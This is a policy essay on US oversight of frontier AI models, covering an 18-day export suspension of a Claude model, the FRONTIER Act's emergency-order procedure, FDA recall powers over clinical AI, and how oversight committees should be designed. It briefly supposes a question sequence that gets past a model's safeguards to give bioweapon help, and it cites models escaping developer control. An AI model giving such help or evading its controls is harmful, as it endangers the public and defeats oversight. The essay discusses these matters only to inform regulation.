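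- On 30 June Commerce told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence, which Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counted as the end of an 18-day standoff.
- On 1 July Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5.

Fable returned with a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier stopped the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. CyberScoop expected the classifier to make Fable harder to use for defensive security work, one of the uses the government wanted from such models.

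The suspension probably didn't make anyone much safer. When Anthropic tested other models, weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, anyone who wanted this particular help could have got it elsewhere during those 18 days.

The episode is also weak evidence of how hospitals would cope with a suspension. Fable 5 had been available for three days, so few hospitals can have depended on it, and older Claude models were still running. Losing a model that hospitals had used for a year would be much worse.

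### The FRONTIER Act's test for an emergency

Six weeks after the Fable order, six members of Congress from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would create a dedicated procedure for suspending models. The bill is not law. The U.S. House referred it to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees on 23 July 2026, and its record showed no further action as of 9 September. If it lapses in January 2027, its sponsors could introduce it again.

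Section 8 of the bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's work on a frontier model, the model's release or its internal use, but only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill uses the same threshold as for its audits, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a weapon, an escape from control, or an act without meaningful human oversight that would be a serious crime, such as murder or assault.

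Help with a weapon counts only if that help is not publicly available, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The risk must also be foreseeable and material, and the developer's work on the model, or its release or use, must materially contribute to the harm.

The bill excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful federal activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to it.

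"Imminent" means that the risk is "present or impending". A court might read this to mean that the danger has to exist now, even if nobody is yet planning an attack, or it might require signs that the disaster itself is close. The difference would matter most for biological weapons, where a model could be dangerous for months before anyone misused it.

The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that, under the bill, the government would learn of far more than it would have the power to act on. Developers would have to report a model that escaped their control even if nobody was hurt, but an emergency order would require the threat of a large event.

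### From provisional order to final order

The procedure for an emergency order has five steps:

1. The Secretary consults the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Secretary doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement and has no duty to consult anybody else.
2. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem. If there is no time, the Secretary can skip this step but must explain why in writing and offer the chance promptly afterwards.
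3. The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once and lasts at most 45 days. It doesn't require a technical assessment.
4. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
5. The Secretary can issue a final order with a written finding of fact. If the department has published relevant test methods, the finding must include an assessment that applies them. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 more at a time on a new finding.

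A model could therefore be unavailable for 135 days before the Secretary had to renew an order. Commerce is also under time pressure, because the Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force. The provisional order lapses after 45 days or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first. If the developer asks for a hearing on day ten and the decision comes on day 40, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order.

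Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. No court could review a provisional order before the final one, except on constitutional grounds. The federal district court in Washington could set aside a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The Secretary would have to lift an order once the model no longer presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

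The bill gives hospitals no formal role in this process. The developer gets the hearing, and only the developer can apply to the Secretary to lift the order. Commerce must publish final orders but need not publish provisional ones, so a hospital might first learn of a suspension when its software stops working. The Secretary must notify four congressional committees within three days, including the House committee that handles most health law but not the Senate's health committee.

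The Under Secretary, the only official with a right to be consulted, would also be very busy. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the Under Secretary's other duties, which include licensing the verification organisations, reviewing confidential reports from developers and revising the thresholds that decide which companies the law covers. A Secretary could still phone the head of the FDA before signing an order, and a careful one would, but in an emergency people tend to skip steps that the procedure doesn't require.

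One of the bill's best features is that the Secretary can restrict particular users, purposes or means of access, or use without specified safeguards, rather than the whole model. The Fable episode shows why this is difficult in practice. A restriction on some users became a suspension for all because the developer couldn't tell which users it covered. A limited order would work better if developers had already labelled their hospital customers and could keep them connected.

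### What the exclusivity clause would leave to FDA

Section 8 would also be the "exclusive means" by which any federal department or official, including the President, could restrict a frontier developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause applies even if that risk is only a substantial part of the reason for the restriction. Any such restriction imposed another way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue over it.

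No court has considered the clause, so its reach is open to interpretation. As written, whether it applies depends on the reason for the action. If FDA recalls a dosing product because it calculates the wrong doses, the reason is ordinary device safety, and the clause shouldn't stop the recall. The clause also protects only a frontier developer's own activities, and the maker of a medical device is usually another company.

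The argument becomes harder when the developer sells the device itself. Suppose FDA recalls it for wrong doses but adds in the recall order that the same model could cause mass casualties. The developer could claim that the catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the reason for the recall and that only Commerce could act. FDA could avoid most of this dispute by proving the device problem separately and leaving the warning about mass casualties to Commerce.

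States would also keep some authority. The clause restricts only the federal government, and another section of the bill preserves state laws on how organisations use AI, provided those laws impose no substantive obligations on developers regarding the model itself. A state health department could probably still tell hospitals to stop using a system.

It is unclear whether the clause would have blocked the Fable order. Anthropic could have argued that Commerce's real concern was cyberattacks, so it had to use section 8. Commerce could have answered that keeping technology from foreigners is a separate ground. Under section 8, the evidence might have been too weak, given Anthropic's finding that other models offered the same help. The bill is awkwardly worded on this point. The weapon test requires help that is "not publicly available", which seems to favour the developer, but the exclusion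 for public information does not cover information that comes only from other foundation models. Showing that other models offer the same help might therefore not be a complete defence.

### Forty hospital products and one dosing fault

All the numbers in this example are invented. Forty products used in 600 hospitals run on the same model. Fourteen of them handle drug doses. The FDA has cleared nine of those as medical devices, and the other five draft summaries or letters that mention doses. The remaining 26 products don't deal with doses and are used to translate, transcribe, sort patients' messages and prepare notes for the next shift.

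The developer updates the model, and it begins to read some daily doses as single doses. A patient who should take 30 milligrams spread over a day may get 30 milligrams three times. Over three weeks, the fault seriously injures 84 patients at 61 hospitals, and nine of them die. No single incident harms more than three people.

The total is well above 50, but the FRONTIER Act's threshold applies to the victims of one incident. Commerce could argue that the faulty update was a single incident with 84 victims, since the bill doesn't define "incident". Even if a court accepted that, the Act would still not cover this type of event. Nobody built a weapon, and the model didn't escape anyone's control. A mistaken dose is not murder or assault in the ordinary legal sense, and a nurse who checks the order may count as meaningful human oversight. The Secretary very probably couldn't use section 8,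 even though nine people died.

FDA could act on the nine devices immediately. It would ask their makers to return to the earlier version of the model or turn off dosing, and if a maker refused, it could order that maker to stop distribution. The legal test for an order would be easy to meet, because the fault has already caused serious injuries and deaths. The agency has much less power over the other five products. It could warn hospitals publicly, or argue that a tool that drafts doses is a device after all, but settling that argument could take longer than the emergency lasts.

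The best remedy is for the developer to restore the old version of the model, which would fix all 14 products in an afternoon. FDA probably can't order this, but it can ask, and a developer facing dozens of lawsuits has good reason to agree.

Suspending the whole model would be a mistake here. The fault injures 28 patients a week, or four a day. Suppose that losing the 14 dosing products for a week would lead to five injuries, because staff would do more calculations by hand. Losing all 40 would lead to 35, through missed messages, poor handovers and delays. The first week would then look like this:

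| Response | Injuries from the fault | Injuries from losing the tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Restore the old version after half a day | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stop the 14 dosing products after one day | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Suspend the model after one day | 4 | 35 | 39 |

With these numbers, suspending the model injures more people than doing nothing. Losing the tools could do far less harm than assumed here, especially once staff got used to working without them, and the harm would vary between hospitals. But stopping only the dosing products removes the same fault and leaves hospitals with more of their tools, so it is better whenever officials can do it just as quickly.

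That depends on knowing which 14 products handle doses. If nobody has a list, the choice may be between suspending everything and waiting. FDA could compile most of the list for devices by asking makers which model they use. For the other products, the developer's customer records are probably the only quick source.

Hospitals can't simply switch to a rival model. FDA cleared each device based on tests of a particular version, and a different model might make different mistakes. Unless the maker's change control plan already covers a replacement, the maker may have to test it and return to FDA. For the first few days, the realistic substitute is a pharmacist with a calculator, so hospitals should practise working that way in advance.

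### The same model and a biological weapon

Now suppose the dosing products work perfectly and nobody has been hurt, but testers find that a certain series of questions gets past the model's safeguards. The model then corrects the mistakes people make when they try to produce a dangerous pathogen, with advice they couldn't get from public sources.

FDA has nothing to recall, because every device does what its maker promised. The FRONTIER Act now fits much better, because one attack could kill far more than 50 people and the bill lists help with a biological weapon. The main dispute would be whether the model's help mattered, which is hard to prove. The eight-week trial with novices, for example, couldn't show whether AI helped them finish the core laboratory tasks. A provisional order would let the Secretary act on a preliminary judgement while scientists gathered better evidence.

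The balance of harms also changes. Suppose experts put the chance of an attack made possible by the model at one in 10,000 each week, and expect such an attack to kill 500,000 people. That is an average of 50 deaths a week, against 35 injuries, most of them not fatal, from suspending the model in hospitals, so suspension is easy to defend. If the chance is one in a million, the average falls to one death every two weeks, and suspension is hard to defend. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of 100, so a good option would be one that works at both ends of the range.

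The Secretary could issue a limited order that cuts off the public chatbot and general developer access but leaves most hospital products running. A dosing product that accepts only a drug, a weight and an age gives an attacker very few ways to exploit the model. A general chatbot that answers any question a hospital's 50,000 employees type is a bigger risk and might have to be shut off too.

Commerce would need other agencies' help to draw that line. CDC or NIH could judge whether the biological advice was dangerous, and FDA could say which products accept free text and which patients can't safely lose. The bill allows the Secretary to consult these agencies but doesn't require it. A small amendment could require the Secretary to consult the health department within a day of any order that affected hospitals. The order could take effect in the meantime. Since the bill lets the Secretary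 lift part of an order, Commerce could reconnect the safer products as the agencies responded.

### What a recall can't bring back

Anthropic could turn Fable off within hours because customers reached it through the company's own service or its cloud partners. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without connecting to the developer. Hospitals have good reason to like this arrangement because it keeps patient records on the hospitals' own computers.

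Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order under the FRONTIER Act covers versions of the model that someone has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, as well as later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and other people who know about the order and act "in concert" with them. A hospital that downloaded the weights last year and runs them alone may not be acting in concert with anyone. This too is an interpretation, and Commerce might take a broader view.

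A broader law wouldn't solve the weapons problem. Hospitals would comply and lose their tools, but someone planning an attack would ignore the law and keep a copy of the model. For a downloadable model, the only reliable time to stop that danger is before the developer releases the weights.

A suspension also doesn't apply to developers in other countries. Anthropic found that other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable, and the order against Anthropic had no effect on Kimi. The EU can restrict a foreign model on its own market, but it can't delete copies elsewhere.

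A downloaded model doesn't change until the hospital changes it, so a developer's update that introduced a fault like the dosing error couldn't spread overnight. A correction would be slow to spread for the same reason. A regulator would have to find every hospital that had installed the faulty version, and the developer may not know which ones had.

Withdrawing a product also leaves its past errors in place. In the example, three weeks of wrong doses would remain in prescriptions, discharge letters and patients' records after the makers had fixed all 14 products, and another doctor might copy one into a new entry months later. Hospitals could find these doses only if their systems had recorded which version of the model produced each one. The recall notice should therefore include the faulty version, the dates it was in use and a request that hospitals check every dose that version produced.

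## Broad and narrow membership compared

A body with many members is more likely to include the experts a decision needs, but a body with few members can act sooner. For example, a recall notice that asks hospitals to check three weeks of old doses should come from people who know how hospitals keep records, while an order against a model that attackers are already using needs one official who can sign it immediately. The law professor Biber (2012) observed that governments always face this choice between combining decisions in one place and dividing them among agencies.

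### The case for many members

Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press in November 2026 that the government was looking at too few kinds of harm. He said the Super Intelligence Force, with an intelligence chief and a Pentagon technology official among its leaders, treats model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, and that this overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He didn't mention patients, but the argument applies to them too, because officials who have spent their careers looking for attackers will probably keep focusing on them.

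In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, Freeman and Rossi (2012) argue that when Congress splits a problem among several agencies, as it often does, the main benefit is that each agency keeps its specialised knowledge, which a merger could destroy. One of their examples is an agreement on electricity transmission lines that required nine agencies to produce a single environmental record. A frontier AI body could gain legal powers through its members in the same way. It might be unable to recall anything itself, but FDA can recall a device and the Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives its users.

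Broad membership may also make decisions easier for the public to accept. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy argue that people would have little faith in a body whose tests reflect only the fears of developers and security agencies and ignore jobs, privacy and inequality. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, so they are unlikely to be hostile to security agencies. Their argument is still a prediction, and giving a labour department a seat wouldn't earn much trust if it never influenced a decision.

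### The case for few members

The White House has used the argument for speed to defend its own reorganisation. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report in The Information, cites an unnamed White House official. The official reportedly said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed why the testing centre's leaders should be closer to the people who decide AI policy. If the White House and one department struggle to coordinate, twelve agencies will probably struggle more.

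Part of the delay in a large body comes from the time members spend briefing each other. Suppose each member needs an hour to explain its findings. If everyone else listens at once, four members need 4 hours and twelve need 12. If each member has to brief every other member separately, one briefing at a time, four members need 12 hours and twelve need 132. A large body therefore needs joint meetings and shared files much more than a small one does.

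Secrets are also harder to keep in a large group. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that a body with early access to every frontier laboratory's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. If each agency that holds a secret has an independent 1 percent chance of losing it, the chance of a leak is 3.9 percent with four agencies and 11.4 percent with twelve.

Finally, a narrow body makes it easier to know whom to blame. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary alone suspend a model (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026), so Congress would know whom to question if the Secretary acted too late. Freeman and Rossi, who generally favour shared authority, accept that agencies with a common job may neglect it and then blame each other. They cite a study of the Chesapeake Bay clean-up, which found that the collaborative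 structure was slow and that there was too little accountability.

But making one person clearly responsible for catastrophes can leave nobody responsible for other harms. In the earlier example of a dosing fault that injured 84 patients, the Commerce Secretary could truthfully say that the law gave them no power to act.

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls for Congress to create a new expert agency. It compares existing technology policy to software full of hasty patches, because the government keeps using laws written for other industries and purposes. On that view, a council of existing regulators would be another patch, since each member would still work under its old statute. The proposal also shows that a single agency can cover a broad subject. Ramzanali and Lenhart want the agency partly because AI depends on data brokers,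 cloud computing, search engines and app stores, which a security-led body would not normally examine.

### Four members or twelve

In this invented example, each member independently has a 0.3 probability of spotting a hazardous model. The chance that all four members of a small body miss it is 0.7⁴, or 0.24, so the body catches it 76 percent of the time. With twelve members, the chance of a miss falls to 0.014, and the body catches it 98.6 percent of the time.

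But members also object to safe models. Suppose each member independently has a 5 percent chance of objecting to a safe model, and any one objection blocks the release. A body of four would then block a safe model 18.5 percent of the time, and a body of twelve 46 percent of the time. If one of the twelve agencies misread a test, patients could have to wait for a useful tool.

The number of objections needed to block a release matters as much as the number of members:

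| Members | Objections needed to block | Hazardous models caught | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 76.0% | 18.5% |
| 12 | 1 | 98.6% | 46.0% |
| 12 | 2 | 91.5% | 11.8% |
| 12 | 3 | 74.7% | 2.0% |

A twelve-member body that needs two objections to block a model catches more hazardous models and blocks fewer safe ones than a four-member body in which each member has a veto. A large body therefore doesn't have to be obstructive, as long as it doesn't give every member a veto.

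### Hierarchies, polyarchies and committees

The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz developed the general theory behind this table in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). People sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and how an organisation arranges its decisions determines how those mistakes add up. In a "hierarchy", a project needs approval at every level, while in a "polyarchy" it goes ahead as soon as any one person approves it.

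Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, add committees of n members in which a project needs at least k approvals. If each member approves with probability p, the committee approves with probability

h = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. In the AI example, p is 0.95 for a safe model and 0.7 for a hazardous one. Giving all twelve members a veto means that k is 12, which is the same acceptance rule as a hierarchy with twelve levels. If any member can start an investigation, the decision to investigate follows the rule of a polyarchy.

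The best value of k depends on how common bad projects are and how much damage they do. Sah and Stiglitz combine these in one number,

β = (1 − α)z₂ / αz₁,

where α is the share of good projects, z₁ the gain from a good one and z₂ the loss from a bad one. Suppose one model in 20 is hazardous. With the probabilities above and twelve members, a rule of two objections works best if releasing a hazardous model does between about 11 and 91 times as much damage as releasing a safe one does good. Above 91, one objection should be enough to block. A serious risk of a biological weapon could easily pass that level, while many faults in clinical software would not.

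They also found that as a committee grows, the best number of approvals to require grows too, but by less than the number of new members. So the number of objections needed to block a decision should usually rise as well. If eight regulators join and each gets its own veto, a single objection from any of them is instead enough to block. The result doesn't apply when the stakes are so high that unanimity is already the best rule.

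Large committees also cost more because every member evaluates every project. If twelve agencies each assigned two scientists to study the same biology file, 24 scientists would be doing work that six might do well. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, recalls a theorem that unreliable parts can make a completely reliable system, but only if there are infinitely many of them, which would require an infinite budget.

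The model assumes that members all want the same thing, have equal ability and communicate only a yes or a no. Real agencies have different goals and can ask for another test. The model also treats a rejected project as permanently lost, whereas a real AI body could approve the release a month later. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining how a voting rule creates mistakes than for predicting how many a particular body will make.

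### Members who think alike, and members who don't

Twelve members are much less useful if they all rely on the same information. Suppose each member spots a hazard with probability 0.3. If members judge independently, four catch it 76 percent of the time and twelve catch it 98.6 percent of the time. If they all follow one shared briefing half the time and judge independently the other half, those figures fall to 53 and 64 percent. If they always follow the briefing, any number of members catches it 30 percent of the time.

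Mistaken objections also become more correlated, so this body blocks fewer safe models. With twelve members who each hold a veto, the share of safe models blocked falls from 46 percent to about 25 percent. It would be odd to welcome this drop, since it happens only because members have stopped checking for themselves.

OpenAI corrected its own HealthBench scores, so twelve agencies that had read only its first figures would all have started from the same error. An agency that ran even a small test of its own would have added more than several agencies that only read the developer's figures carefully.

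Members also differ in which hazards they are likely to spot. Suppose four security agencies each have a 0.3 chance of spotting a cyber hazard, and eight other regulators each have a 0.02 chance. Together, the four agencies catch it 76 percent of the time, and adding the other eight regulators raises this to only 80 percent. Now suppose the hazard is bad advice about chest pain, and the four security agencies each have a 0.02 chance of spotting it. Together, they catch it 8 percent of the time. Adding one health authority with a 0.3 chance raises this to 35 percent.

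For clinical harm, then, one suitable member is far more useful than several unsuitable ones. The two-objection rule can also fail in this case. If only the health authority understands the problem, it will be the only member to object, and the body will release the model anyway.

### A right to raise an alarm

A body can avoid this by giving many members the right to raise an alarm and only a few the right to block. An alarm would require the core members to review the evidence, run another test if necessary and reply in writing by a deadline.

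Suppose the core has four members, each with a veto, and eight outside regulators can raise alarms, with the original probabilities of 0.3 and 0.05. The core catches 76 percent of hazardous models on its own. If it also acts on four out of five correct alarms from the outside regulators, the total rises to 94 percent. If it acts on one in 20 of their false alarms, the share of safe models it blocks rises only from 18.5 to 19.9 percent.

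That is a very good trade, but it depends on the core taking alarms seriously. If the core acts on only one correct alarm in five, the body catches 81 percent of hazards, and the eight outsiders add only five percentage points. The deadline and the written answer are meant to prevent this.

Checking alarms also takes time. For roughly a third of safe models, at least one of the eight would raise a false alarm. If each check takes two days, the average delay across safe models is about 16 hours, which is tolerable before a release but too long during an attack. In an emergency, the core should be able to act first and respond to the alarm afterwards.

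### What shared regulation has shown so far

Governments have a lot of experience with shared authority. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* cites research finding that the average American law gives powers to almost three executive agencies and that most joint policymaking is voluntary. But nobody has randomly assigned problems to one agency or several, so most of the evidence comes from case studies and audits.

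Freeman and Rossi's article is largely conceptual, with examples from many fields. As a White House adviser in 2009 and 2010, Freeman worked on several of the initiatives it describes, though the article relies only on public documents about them. One example is the joint rulemaking by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the road safety regulator. In Freeman and Rossi's view, it showed the car industry and environmental groups that the two agencies were now aligned, so neither side could easily play one agency against the other.

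They don't measure whether joint decisions turned out better, and they say improvement isn't guaranteed. They also warn that one powerful agency can dominate the others, which would give the same result as putting that agency in charge. This might happen on an AI council with eleven civilian members and the NSA if only the NSA could see the classified tests.

Agencies can coordinate closely even if their powers are completely different, and sharing the same powers doesn't ensure that they will. *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2019) treats overlap and coordination as separate choices and examines the harm from confusing them. FDA could therefore coordinate with Commerce's testers without either gaining the other's authority.

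In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US federal government for Congress, found that fragmented financial regulation had produced inefficiency, inconsistent supervision of similar firms and uneven protection for consumers. The audit doesn't show whether a single regulator would have done better. Britain had a single main financial regulator before the 2008 crisis, and Northern Rock, a bank it supervised, still collapsed in 2007. One country's experience can't settle the question, but it is a good reason not to assume that consolidation would fix the faults GAO found.

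Responsibility for food safety is even more divided. Fifteen federal agencies have some part in it, according to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship. GAO has kept federal food oversight on its list of high-risk programmes since 2007, partly because of this fragmentation. In 2010 a salmonella outbreak linked to eggs made more than 1,900 people ill. Agriculture Department staff had been grading eggs at one of the farms involved and had seen dirty conditions there, but they didn't tell FDA, which was responsible for the safety of the eggs.

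The egg case poses problems for both sides. The government had an observer in the right place, as supporters of broad membership would want, but the system still failed because the observer had no duty to report what they saw. A single food agency might have made a report more likely, though large agencies also lose information between offices. One outbreak can't show how often such failures happen.

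American biotechnology policy is probably a closer parallel to frontier AI oversight, because it also covers one technology used in many products. Since 1986 the Coordinated Framework has divided the work among the Agriculture Department, EPA and FDA under existing laws. A maize plant engineered to kill insects can involve all three, with the Agriculture Department assessing the risk to other plants, EPA the pesticide and FDA the food.

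Two cases show where this arrangement had trouble:

- **StarLink maize.** EPA approved it in 1998 for animal feed but not for human food, because of questions about allergies. In 2000 it turned up in taco shells, and companies recalled hundreds of products. Each agency had a defined job, but farmers and grain elevators couldn't keep the two supplies apart.
- **Engineered mosquitoes.** The company Oxitec spent years dealing with FDA over mosquitoes meant to reduce the wild population. In 2017 FDA clarified that EPA should regulate mosquitoes intended for that purpose.

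The framework has still handled many products without a new agency, so these failures don't prove that it was a poor choice, but they do suggest problems an AI body should expect. Approving a model for office work but not for medical advice may be as hard to enforce as approving maize only for cattle. A product that doesn't fit any regulator's category can also go a long time without oversight. The comparison is limited because a seed company can't quickly change every plant already in the field, while a developer can update a model in thousands of products at once.

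### Who pays for the body

An oversight body's independence from AI developers depends on its funding as well as its membership. If the body were modelled on FINRA, developers would pay for their own oversight. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare this to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis.

FINRA tries to limit the problem by requiring more public governors than industry ones on its board. But the three authors also warn of "composition drift", in which public members can acquire new conflicts of interest and the board's attention can move away from public priorities, even though public members still have a majority on paper. For example, a retired health official might take a consulting job with a company that sells clinical AI. An annual check of members' interests would catch more of these conflicts than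 a check at appointment.

The proposal would separate three jobs in both structure and funding: setting safety standards, providing shared testing equipment and software, and evaluation. AI industry money would not fund the standards work, but developers could pay for the shared equipment and software. This is sensible because a developer has less to gain from buying servers for everyone than from influencing what counts as a pass. Congress would still have to provide steady public money for the standards work.

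Independent evaluation firms have a similar problem. AP pointed out that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promote the use of such firms, but their companies can limit the firms' access or stop using them. An evaluator that expects to need the developer's permission again has a reason to soften its criticism.

### Capture of sectoral regulators

Sectoral regulators aren't automatically independent either. FDA gets nearly half of its budget from fees paid by the companies it regulates, and HHS is funding clinical AI agents that FDA will have to judge. An HHS member might want safer models but also want them in hospitals quickly.

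Freeman and Rossi think that dividing authority usually makes capture harder, because an interest group has to influence several agencies. A stronger agency can also support a weaker one. But if each agency has a veto, capturing one may be enough to block them all. They cite reporting from the financial crisis that large banks appealed to Treasury and the Federal Reserve, which apparently undermined the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's efforts to modify mortgages and deal with failing banks.

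The effect of a veto depends on which decision it blocks. If every member must approve a model's release, the developer has to persuade all of them, whereas if every member must approve a suspension, the developer needs only one member to block it. Giving members vetoes over both decisions makes a model hard to release, but also hard to withdraw if it turns out to be dangerous.

### Commerce's testing centre and the White House

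The testing centre's informal reporting line to the White House, which AP reported in November 2026, creates a different kind of dependence. AP relied on two former government officials who it said knew about continuing conversations. It did not name them because they wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

In October, Reuters had already described a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. Both reports rely on unnamed officials, but they come from different news organisations and describe a similar change. It is fairly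 likely that the White House now has more influence over the centre, although neither report shows that anyone altered a test result.

Critics cited by AP fear that the White House could politicise the centre's work or soften findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told AP she hopes for nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both effects could occur together, so the centre might get enough staff to test models properly but then find it harder to publish what they learned.

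This is difficult to judge because the centre has stopped publishing reports on AI systems, and Congress began asking why in August. If the reports were still coming out, an outside scientist could compare them with other tests and notice a suspicious omission. An informal reporting line does more damage when the public can't see the work. Freeman and Rossi found that informal agreements between agencies are among the hardest kinds of coordination for the public and Congress to monitor.

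### More members under one president

The President appoints the secretaries of HHS, Transportation and Labor and can dismiss them, so adding their departments to a federal body would not give it three members independent of the White House. If he wants a model released, he can influence several votes at once, much like the shared briefing in the earlier arithmetic. Fixed terms offer some protection, but perhaps not much. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission even though the law allowed removal only for specified causes.

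Central appointment also makes quality less steady. *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) finds, in a model, that the quality of managers varies more over time when fewer people appoint them. A very capable person at the top chooses good managers throughout the organisation, but an incapable one can do just as much harm. The result is theoretical and concerns managers rather than presidents, but it suggests that a twelve-member council could be excellent under one administration and poor under the next.

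More members can still add independent sources of evidence, even if they don't add independent votes. A change of President doesn't alter FDA's injury reports, and the agency's career reviewers have their own records and legal duties. A political appointee could refuse to act on the reviewers' analysis, but a congressional committee or a court might later obtain it.

A statute can strengthen this. Shah (2019) argues in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that laws requiring agencies to coordinate can give ordinary executive agencies some of the insulation of independent commissions. She warns that such laws may also blur lines of accountability and interfere with the President's management of the government. Freeman and Rossi are more comfortable with presidential control and think presidential leadership is crucial to good coordination, a view that is more persuasive when the President wants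 the agencies to look for problems.

Real independence would require some members to owe their jobs to someone else. State health officials are one possibility, since governors of both parties appoint them. State regulators already sit on the Financial Stability Oversight Council as nonvoting members. The EU's AI Board has an advantage here because its voting members come from 27 governments. Publishing test methods, dissents and, where security allows, results would also help, and it wouldn't require new members.

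### Three designs and three emergencies

Three possible versions of an American oversight body differ in their membership. The small core has Commerce's testing centre, the NSA, CISA and the Department of Energy. The full council adds eight civilian departments and regulators, including a health authority, and every member votes. The mixed design keeps the core permanent and brings in sectoral members when a risk involves their field.

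| Problem | Small core | Full council | Core with called-in members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast cyber threat | Acts quickly, but may cut off hospitals without knowing it | Too slow unless the chair can act alone | Acts quickly, then gets advice on which services to restore |
| Biological capability | Can test the model, but has little experience of outbreaks | Has the right people, and several who don't need the secret | Works well, because a test score can trigger the call |
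| Slow patient harm | Probably misses it | Best chance of noticing | Fails if the core must notice first |

If criminals used a newly released model to break into water utilities and hospitals on a Friday evening, the small core could agree on an order in an hour or two. A full council could let its chair act alone in emergencies, but it would then function as a small core for the first night. The mixed design would let the core act at once and bring in HHS and Treasury within hours to identify hospitals and banks that need limited access.

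Speed also depends on the developer. Even if the body decides within an hour, its order may take days to carry out if the developer has no ready way to suspend the system or shut it down. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House in July 2026, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to do both.

**A biological capability.** Suppose testers find before release that a model can correct mistakes in dangerous laboratory work. Energy's scientists can confirm the finding, but CDC knows more about how an outbreak would spread and what hospitals would need. A full council would include a health authority, but it would also share the details with agencies that have nothing to add. Adding CDC, NIH and HHS's emergency response office to the core would bring the total to seven agencies. If each agency has a 1 percent chance of a leak, the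 chance of at least one leak is 6.8 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for the core alone and 11.4 percent for the full council.

The mixed design is best here and easy to operate. Testers already measure biological ability, so the rules can require bringing in the health members when any score exceeds a threshold. The few days or weeks available are enough to do this if the officials already have clearances.

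**Slow patient harm.** A model update makes clinical assistants slightly too reassuring about chest pain. Over six months, a few patients at each of 200 hospitals go home when they should have stayed. No single case looks unusual, and security test results don't change. The small core would be very unlikely to notice, while a health authority on the full council could compare its injury reports and ask the testers about the update.

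Even the full council could miss many of these injuries, because FDA receives few reports about products that aren't devices. The mixed design could do as well as the council once the health authority joins, but someone must first decide to call it in.

### Who calls in the health authority

If the core makes that decision, the mixed design loses most of its value for catching patient harm. In the earlier example, four security agencies notice a clinical hazard only 8 percent of the time. They can't call in a health authority about a problem they haven't noticed, so the body's chance of catching it stays at 8 percent, however good the health authority is. If the health authority can join on its own initiative, the chance rises to 35 percent.

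A core may also notice a problem and prefer not to invite anyone, because another member means more questions, a possible delay and one more agency that could leak. The chair might sincerely believe that a matter is mainly about cybersecurity when hospitals are the most exposed targets. A rule that the core will consult others "as appropriate" therefore gives a sectoral regulator little assurance of being consulted.

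There are four reasonable ways to make the call, and each covers a weakness in the others:

- **The chair calls.** This is quick and works for obvious cases, but the chair can leave out an inconvenient agency.
- **A fixed trigger calls.** A biology score or a number of injury reports brings the agency in automatically. It is hard to evade but can't anticipate every danger.
- **The agency calls itself in.** It can act on evidence that only it has, but some agencies may join too often to protect their territory.
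- **An outsider calls.** A state health department, auditor or hospital group can ask for a review if the federal agency is slow or under political pressure, though the body will have to sort out weak requests.

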